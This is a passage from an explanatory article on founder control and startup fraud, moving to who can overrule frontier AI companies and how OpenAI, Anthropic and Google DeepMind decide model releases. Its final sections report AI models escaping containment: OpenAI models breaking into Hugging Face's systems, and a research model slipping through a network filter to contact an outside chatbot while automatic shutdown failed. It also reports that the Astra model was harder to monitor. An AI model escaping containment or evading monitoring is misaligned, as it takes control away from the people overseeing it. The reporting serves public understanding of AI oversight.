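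Dyck and colleagues have since expanded their sample to 654 startups. In the new abstract, they still call governance the strongest predictor of fraud but no longer give the 88% figure.

### The test on newly public companies

Some frauds are never detected, and the chance of detection may differ between companies. Suppose 4% of startups commit fraud whoever controls the board, but outsiders catch half of the frauds at founder-controlled startups and only 30% of those at other startups. The recorded fraud rates would then be 2% and 1.2%. The rate for founder-controlled startups would be two-thirds higher only because a larger share of their frauds was caught.

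The bias could also go the other way, because a founder with no investors watching from the board may find it easier to hide a fraud. The recorded gap would then be too small. But investors who control a board might quietly replace a dishonest founder without anyone going to court, which would make founder control look worse than it is.

Dyck and colleagues try to avoid this problem by studying companies that have just gone public, all of which must publish accounts and are watched closely by lawyers looking for mistakes. Their sample has 4,094 companies. Among the venture-backed ones, 8.6% faced a class action covering a period that began within two years of the listing, compared with 3.4% of the others. These figures exclude dismissed suits.

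Some of that difference arises because venture-backed companies differ from others in industry, size and growth. After adjusting for these factors, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or about four more sued companies in every hundred. The paper's headline claim that venture-backed companies are 54% more likely to face fraud charges comes from dividing those 4.4 points by the average rate of 8.1%.

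This gap relates to venture capital, so it doesn't show whether founder control is to blame. A second test covered only venture-backed companies that had gone public. Those whose founders controlled the board in the year before the listing had a lawsuit rate 3.5 percentage points higher, a difference equal to 42% of the average rate. For companies with super-voting shares, the difference was 6.6 points, or 80% of the average rate.

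The figures from Dyck and colleagues don't show that the problem grew as founders gained power. Once they allow for company size and growth, the gap between venture-backed and other companies is 4.3 points from 2013 to 2023 and 4.5 points in the decade before. The earlier gap isn't statistically significant, largely because fewer companies went public then. The similar sizes of the two gaps seem to weaken the claim in their November 2025 draft that the gap was especially large after 2010, when founder-friendly terms were spreading. The February version likewise attributes the gap mainly to the years from 2013 to 2023.

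### Does founder control cause fraud?

The paper describes its predictive analysis as "correlational and not causal". The same team made a stronger claim in a summary for ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, calling venture fraud "the predictable outcome" of a market that had made founders harder to monitor.

The study's best evidence for a causal link comes from comparing each startup with itself in other years. In this comparison, the link between founder control and fraud became slightly stronger. If founders' personalities explained the whole link, it should have disappeared, because a founder's personality is much the same from year to year. An unusually pushy founder, for example, might both insist on controlling the board and exaggerate the company's results. Fraud was also least common where investors controlled the board, more common where founders and investors shared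 control, and most common where founders controlled it, as one would expect if supervision by investors prevents some fraud.

Changes within a company over time could still make the link between founder control and fraud misleading. A startup that suddenly becomes fashionable can demand better terms from investors, including more founder control, and it also has more hype to live up to. Fraud may also come before control. According to the SEC, Holmes was making false claims about four years before she asked for super-voting shares. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, had control of FTX from the start.

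The data also lack board information for 72.5% of the company-years. For class actions, Dyck and colleagues didn't know when the fraud had begun, so they assumed it was the year of the listing. The comparison within companies is especially unreliable for the number of investors. A fraudulent startup's record stops in the year the fraud begins, and since startups usually add investors over time, the number will tend to be highest in that year whether or not it has anything to do with the fraud. A similar trend over time can't easily explain the result for boards, because founders tend to lose control as their companies age.

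Dyck and colleagues also used the money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies, to identify periods when supervision would weaken for reasons unrelated to any one startup. When pension funds and similar investors put more into private companies generally, some of the money reaches startups, and venture funds compete harder for deals. Startups that raised their first round in such a hot market were more likely to commit fraud later. For the same moderately large rise in valuations, the increase was 27% in the simple comparison and 139% in the one based on buyout money.

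This is closer to an experiment, but it tests the effect of hot markets rather than founder control. Hot markets may also rush investors into checking less before they invest. In the comparison based on buyout money, hot markets clearly led to more investors per startup, but their effect on founder control was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why*, by Davis, gives a figure of 19% from the revised paper. Davis also quotes another fraud researcher, Tim Weiss, who thinks today's AI boom is the kind of market that tempts founders into fraud. That is a reasonable guess based on earlier booms, but the fraud data can't yet confirm it because they end in 2023.

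### Lawsuits as a measure of fraud

Dyck and colleagues use "fraud" to mean alleged fraud. Their count includes 102 startups that faced only dismissed suits or news reports, and many of the others settled without admitting anything. The researchers include dismissed suits because suing is expensive and unpleasant, so few people do it without a reason, and because judges often dismiss cases on procedural grounds. For example, one investor's suit against the startup Spartan Micro ended because the contract required private arbitration, and the judge never considered whether the claims were true.

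Research on lawsuits involving venture capital firms gives some reason for doubt. In *A Fresh Look at VC Litigation*, Cable and Strauss (2026) searched court records from 2014 to 2025 and found that nearly a quarter of the firms they studied had sued or been sued. That is more than most people in the industry would expect, but it includes contract and employment disputes as well as fraud, and it is well below the rate for public companies.

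Lawsuits rose gradually along with venture investment and did not jump after scandals. When courts made one kind of claim harder to win, lawyers switched to another. Larger firms were more likely to be sued, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*. In a typical example from the post, a former employee of the startup Teespring won a judgment against the company, but it had no money left, so he sued one of its investors.

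If plaintiffs choose whom to sue as much for their money as for their misconduct, counting lawsuits will exaggerate fraud at rich companies. This is probably less of a problem for Dyck and colleagues, who adjust for valuation and money raised, and whose cases are mostly against startups and founders rather than their wealthy backers. Excluding dismissed suits and news reports also left most of the link between founder control and fraud intact. But Epstein (2026), in *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation*, goes too far in treating weak governance as the single explanation for both studies' findings, because lawsuits against investors could become more common without any change in how startups are run.

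Cable and Strauss don't think courts should make investors responsible for policing startups. They argue that venture capital could hardly exist in its present form if funds had the legal duties of an auditor. They may be right, but exempting investors leaves more of the policing to the founder's own board.

### What happens to founders after an accusation

Fraud accusations don't seem to end founders' careers, so the threat of one may not keep unsupervised founders honest. Dyck and colleagues matched each accused founder with one who had never been accused but was similar in age, sex, education, industry and experience. Over the next six years, the accused founders started new venture-backed companies about as often as the others.

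Some of the accused founders may have done nothing wrong, and if so, investors would be right to back them again. The count also gives every new company equal weight, whether the accused founder raised $1 million from strangers or $100 million from leading funds.

### What founder control might be worth

Founder control may also make companies more valuable, which could offset the losses from fraud. In the earlier example, founder control raised the rate of detected fraud from 1.5% to 2.8%. If every fraud wiped out the investment, a fund would break even if founder control made its other companies worth about 1.3% more. Studies of whether founders add that much have mixed results, but a fund could reasonably believe they do.

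That calculation leaves out patients and customers, so Dyck and colleagues argue that a level of fraud that suits investors can still be too high for society.

### Harms that the fraud data leave out

Dyck and colleagues exclude bribery, antitrust cases, labour violations and personal misconduct. They count a lawsuit only if it alleges that a founder or company misrepresented something important. Benchmark's suit against Kalanick might qualify, since it accused him of withholding information to gain board seats. The harassment that Susan Fowler reported and the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg would not qualify.

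Their results are therefore little evidence of whether founder control makes accidents more likely. A company that sold a dangerous product but told its investors the truth about it would look the same in these data as a company that had harmed nobody.

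## Who can overrule the founders of frontier AI companies

An AI model could be a dangerous product of this kind, and investors might know about the danger and still want the company to sell it. It therefore matters whether anyone besides the chief executive of a frontier AI developer can stop a release, and whether anyone can dismiss a chief executive who won't listen. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have given some power to people who are supposed to look after the public's interest. The founders of Meta and of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have nearly all the power at their companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose managers can overrule it.

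### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the subsidiary that sold its products. Microsoft and other investors had put in billions of dollars but could not vote the directors out. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

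Fortune (2026) reported that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

People still disagree about why the board acted. According to Fortune, safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety. It found that the directors acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to dismiss him. OpenAI published only a short summary of the review, so outsiders can't tell which incidents destroyed the trust. Uber did much the same with Covington's findings in 2017.

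Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, and the case was in court in May 2026. Mira Murati, who had been chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly replaced Altman, later testified under oath by video. When lawyers asked whether Altman had been honest with her by that autumn, she answered "Not always", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. She also said he had falsely claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

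If Murati is right about that assurance, WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety is hard to maintain, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety checks have a safety problem even if no particular product worries them. Her evidence is one side's account, though, and by the time she testified, she and Musk each ran an AI company. The corporate structure that Musk objected to was still in place in November 2026.

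### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI adopted that structure in October 2025, when it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI confirmed this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who had been reviewing the restructuring.

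The memorandum also covers model releases. Normally an internal group advises on a model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. But the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures, and it can overrule Altman by halting a release, even if the model meets all of OpenAI's safety thresholds.

The weak point is that the foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners who are very critical of OpenAI. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, 2026. Christiano can also attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. The memorandum had given the foundation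 a year to add a director who didn't serve on both boards, and he joined about six weeks before the deadline.

If Kolter and Christiano wanted the foundation to replace the company's directors for backing a dangerous release, they would need six votes, assuming the foundation decides by simple majority. They would have to persuade four people who are themselves company directors. The committee's right to halt a release is probably more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to vote for their own removal.

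Musk's lawsuit also revealed information about directors' outside investments. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts Altman's personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. One example is a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares. The campaigners call this self-dealing. The investments alone don't prove that OpenAI got a bad deal, since it needs enormous numbers of chips and directors with a conflict can leave a decision to their colleagues. But this works only if the board has enough directors without a conflict.

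Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 terms protect the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. She still worries that directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has responded by keeping Kolter off the company's board and adding Christiano on similar terms.

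### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 to start their own company, which is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before the offering, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
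| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
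| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The Class F share gives the founders far more votes than their other shares would. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. On that estimate, each founder owns about 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2%. With ordinary super-voting shares, they would then need about fifty votes per share to keep a majority, but the Class F share gives them 50.1% of the votes regardless of how little they own.

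No founder has this power alone, because any four of the seven can decide how to cast the vote (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. A founder who quits or sells too many shares can lose their place in the group, and the Class F share disappears if the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. This is a real difference from a company with one dominant founder, but the seven have worked together for years, and two of them, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, are siblings.

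The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Four were in office in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a physicist at Harvard

Anthropic's trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, so those early choices may still influence who is elected. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer who otherwise finds the design interesting, told Stokel-Walker that it is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Theranos showed that distinguished people can oversee a technology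 badly. But Anthropic's trustees mainly pick directors, so they need to judge people well more than they need to judge models well.

### Whether the trust could dismiss Amodei or stop a release

The trust chose four of the seven directors, and that majority could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three objected. Two of those three are the Amodeis, and the founders' votes can decide who the third is. If one of the trust's directors refused to act, the trust could appoint someone else.

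This works only if the trust fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post from early October on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that one seat had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules in force before the share offering, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He presumably couldn't have broken a tie about his own job, but he might have been able to break one about delaying a product.

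Amodei could also lose his job but stay on the board, because the founders' votes control his seat. Kalanick did this at Uber in 2017, and his staying on the board led to a lawsuit.

It is less clear who could stop a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus, that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, says the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust would apparently have to do this through the directors it appoints. It gets advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so its directors would have time to object.

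Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that management must defer to the board over a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in late October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both to the board.

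Anthropic has voluntarily held back products. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at cybersecurity work, and it has chosen not to develop image and video generators. These decisions are some evidence about the executives' intentions, but not that anyone could have overruled the executives if they had wanted to go ahead.

### How Anthropic's arrangement can change

The rules for changing the trust are hard to establish, partly because the trust agreement was still private in early October. loops found nothing in the company's charter at that time that let other shareholders override the trust without its consent, but presumed that the agreement let some large majority of them dissolve the trust. According to Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled reference site, an earlier charter had at least one way to override the trust, a vote by holders of 85% of the voting power.

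The prospectus added the employees' Class E shares, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' votes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's survival in a serious dispute with the founders would depend on employees siding with it. OpenAI's employees faced a similar choice in 2023, and nearly all of them sided with the chief executive.

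The arrangement also changes automatically as founders leave. Once the Class F share is gone, the trust will have the largest say. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, so nobody will be able to replace the whole board at one meeting. Companies once used staggered terms mainly to discourage hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people gaining control of AI.

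### Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

Meta and SpaceX have much simpler arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg's super-voting shares let him outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, so they can propose changes at an annual meeting but can't pass one that he opposes. Some of them tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety on Meta's platforms, but the company resisted and they had no way to make Zuckerberg deal with it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

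SpaceX went public in 2026 on terms that concentrated power in Musk's hands and let him keep control of its board, according to Ya Libnan. He could therefore approve the release of an xAI model even if every other shareholder wanted to delay it.

Investors have mostly been willing to buy shares on these terms. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This difference may exist because better companies can demand more control for their founders. The figures also measure only returns to shareholders, who may profit from a product that harms other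 people.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, runs it but does not control its owner, Alphabet. Alphabet's management can replace him or overrule him on a release without asking shareholders. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes, so they have the final say.

A company isn't always safer when its founder is easy to overrule. If Hassabis wanted another three months of testing and Alphabet wanted to catch up with a competitor, Alphabet could insist on an earlier release. A founder's control protects the public when the founder is the more cautious party. OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements are meant to provide a cautious overseer whoever the chief executive is.

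### How this compares with Theranos, FTX and Uber

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who else can stop a release | Has a board dismissed the founder in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the foundation appoints | The foundation's safety committee | Yes, in 2023, for four days |
| Anthropic | The board, where the trust appoints four of seven directors | Presumably the board | No |
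| SpaceX (xAI) | Nobody, in practice, without Musk's consent | Nobody, in practice, without Musk's consent | No |
| Meta | Nobody, in practice, without Zuckerberg's consent | Nobody, in practice, without Zuckerberg's consent | No |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's management | No |

Meta and SpaceX are the closest to Theranos, where Holmes could outvote everybody else. As listed companies, they must publish audited accounts, which would make it much harder to invent revenue as Holmes did or to lose track of bank accounts as FTX did. But a financial audit doesn't check whether a company's AI models are dangerous.

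Anthropic is listed on Nasdaq, but because the trust chooses most of its directors, the exchange treats it as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the one requiring an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

OpenAI's overlapping boards partly resemble the arrangement between FTX and Alameda, where Bankman-Fried was on both sides of every loan and nobody negotiated for the exchange. But nobody has shown that OpenAI's directors misused the foundation's powers, the conditions they agreed to are public, and Kolter and Christiano sit on only one of the two boards. The other nine people must nonetheless decide for the foundation when its mission conflicts with the profits of a company they also direct.

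Uber is the most useful comparison for OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023. Kalanick resigned under pressure from Uber's investors, who lacked the votes to dismiss him but whose money the company needed. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, but he returned because the company couldn't do without the employees with scarce skills who wanted him back.

Investors may have less of this informal power over Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the company had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and was bringing in more cash than it spent. A fund that refused to invest therefore could not force a founder out as Uber's investors did. But Anthropic had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. Amazon and Google supply some of that computing power, so they could put pressure on Anthropic even though their Class N shares carry almost no votes.

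### Directors who are too weak, or who answer to nobody

Some critics think that boards with a public mission are too weak, and their best evidence is the dismissal of Altman. A board's formal power is worth little if employees can reverse its decisions by threatening to leave. Employees who own shares also lose money if a dismissal or a delay lowers the company's value. But Altman's dismissal is a single case, and the directors gave the staff only a vague reason for it. A board that published specific evidence of a danger might keep the support of more employees.

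Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries instead that such directors have too much freedom. His example in Fortune is Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the brand said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven US states responded by selling pension holdings worth almost $1 billion. Fried said the board members could do whatever they wanted, no matter how much it cost Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". He had assumed nobody would copy the arrangement, until OpenAI did something similar.

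The same board can be too weak on some decisions and unchecked on others. When staff and investors care intensely about a decision, as they did when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, they can force the directors to reverse it. When the decision is about which research to fund or whom to appoint to the next vacant board seat, nobody threatens to resign, so the directors can make poor choices for years.

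Anthropic accepts part of Fried's criticism. It warned investors in its prospectus that it may take decisions that conflict with their financial interests, and it defended the founders' votes by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It declined to comment further to Reuters. A reasonable argument for its position is that trustees whom shareholders could dismiss would be useless when caution costs shareholders money, so the trustees have to answer to someone else.

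California's attorney general has at least partial oversight of OpenAI, with the power to hold its foundation to its memorandum. Anthropic's trustees have no obvious equivalent overseer, since they choose their own successors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that they run a "purpose trust", which is managed to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. It therefore has no ordinary beneficiaries who would complain if the trustees neglected their work. loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the related voting agreement, which would at least let outsiders see what the trustees have promised to do and who can remove them.

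## Who decides that an AI model is safe to release

A board or trust can stop a dangerous release only if it learns of the danger in time, and it relies on the company's staff to tell it. The rules those staff follow are mostly public. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first "frontier safety framework", a plan for testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when it finds them. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

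### From test results to a signature at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test models for three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well.

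A release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, with warning levels fixed in advance, and write a report on what the model can do.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for slower checks first, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk remains.
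4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards.
5. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides and accepts the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

This was still the arrangement in November 2026, according to Stokel-Walker.

The advisory group is OpenAI's second line of defense, and it isn't very independent. Altman or his delegate appoints its members and its chair for one-year terms. Either of them can also decide without the group's advice, so that the group can't block a release by delaying. But OpenAI requires a written record of the group's reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary, which makes it harder for an executive to overrule the group quietly.

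### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic relies less on fixed test levels and more on written arguments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models and on whether the benefits justify them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, divides its argument about misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) into eight claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, although Claude is the family of models being assessed and so hardly an independent reviewer. For its most capable models, Anthropic also promises a review by at least one outside expert with no stake in the result.

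According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy gives two senior executives, the board and the trust each a chance to veto big advances in capability. Anthropic says a later revision also requires regular briefings for the trust. But Mowshowitz points out that the company can change the policy at any time. This makes the veto weaker than the trust's power to appoint directors, which comes with the share it holds.

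Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much these decisions depend on judgement. The company counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts it as met if AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as before, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. "Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which gives a ninefold improvement, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

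*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the SEC it had met this threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the company's research is going and the second is about a single model. An outsider could hardly have predicted either statement from test scores.

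The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework require a safety case before the general release of a model that has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough to use, and the aviation and nuclear power industries already rely on them. Internal councils decide whether the argument is good enough. More people take part in the decision than at OpenAI, but they all work for the company that wants to sell the model.

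### Schuett's proposal for an internal auditor

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt the three lines model, in which research and product teams are responsible for the risks of the AI models they build. He argued that this would help a company find risks that nobody was responsible for, which was the problem with Uber's test cars.

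Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) concentrated on the third line, internal audit. An internal auditor would check whether the company has a sound way of deciding if a model could help make a weapon, but wouldn't have to make that decision herself. For instance, she could pick a past release and ask who ran each test, what they left out and whether anyone changed the warning level afterwards. She would also report on risks to the board without going through the chief executive, and employees could bring concerns to her. Schuett acknowledged that an auditor slows the company down, can fall under management's influence and may not recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious because the field has so few settled practices.

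OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this:

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the risk | Altman or his delegate, who accepts what remains | Senior executives |
| Challenges the assessment | Safety Advisory Group, which reports to Altman or his delegate | Outside reviewers, for the most capable models |
| Checks the process | Outside auditors for information security; a yearly assessment of one framework by OpenAI itself | Outside reviewers of the risk reports |
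| Oversees all of this | The foundation's safety committee | The board, with briefings for the trust |

OpenAI's gap is in the third row. It has outside auditors for its information security, but in its published frameworks it doesn't assign an internal auditor to check release decisions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to Schuett's proposal. It calls for companies to assign separate responsibility for managing the most serious risks, monitoring them, overseeing that work and giving the board independent assurance, which it says a head of internal audit could provide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the code, assigns oversight to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary but doesn't identify who gives that board independent assurance. The framework is a public summary, and a fuller internal document may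 identify them.

### Skipped and shortened reviews

A careful release process is of little use if an executive can get around it, and Mira Murati's testimony suggests that this could happen at OpenAI. She testified that Altman falsely told her that lawyers had let a new model skip its safety review. Harrison Dupré's article on her testimony includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI.

Murati was describing her time as chief technology officer, and OpenAI has rewritten its framework since she left. The advisory group would now expect a report on any major new model, so it would probably notice if one was missing. But Altman would no longer need a lawyer's clearance to go ahead without the group's advice, because the framework already lets him. The safety committee is the only remaining obstacle, and it would have to find out in time. OpenAI could partly fix this with little effort by requiring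 any lawyer who grants an exemption to send it to the reviewers in writing.

Executives can also keep the review but leave too little time for it. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful but that it hadn't cut corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months now sometimes got days. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. That month, it also revised its framework to rely more on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases.

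Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, since a computer can run in an hour what used to take a team a week. But automation doesn't help much with laboratory trials or with experts who need time to think of new attacks, which are the checks OpenAI keeps for doubtful cases. A fixed launch date also pressures reviewers to decide that a case isn't doubtful. Theranos's scientists faced the same kind of pressure in 2013, when they had about two months to prepare their tests for Walgreens.

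### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a different and still unreleased model, might be its first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its framework. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

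The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August it was still planning the revision.

OpenAI largely did what it had promised. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But some work on Astra continued where OpenAI judged that the work met the new security requirements. Since OpenAI wrote the requirements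 and judged its own compliance, outsiders couldn't tell whether this counted as the halt it had promised.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and would need stronger safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026), OpenAI's own research found that Astra was harder to monitor. Turner, Scorah and Koch help AI whistleblowers and are severe critics of OpenAI, but if they are right, monitoring, one of the main safeguards, became weaker as the danger grew.

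The second pause followed a failure of the new controls. In August, OpenAI had told staff to stop an activity if monitors detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, as seems likely, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

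OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The control works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and if the control fails, the models' output stops too.

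According to the same article's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation. Employees then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Finally, OpenAI releases it to customers. The model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence isn't good enough. The advisory group may check these decisions, and the foundation's safety committee oversees them.

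Earlier review makes sense because a model can do damage before anyone proposes to sell it. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, so a review just before release would have missed it. OpenAI also wants written safety evidence before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so at that time they were a goal rather than a working requirement.

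The pauses are good evidence that safety concerns can delay OpenAI's work and cost it money. Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But the pauses don't show whether anyone could make an unwilling chief executive pause. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention the advisory group or the safety committee, and by September Altman had publicly accepted the case for slowing down.

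### Commitments that companies have changed

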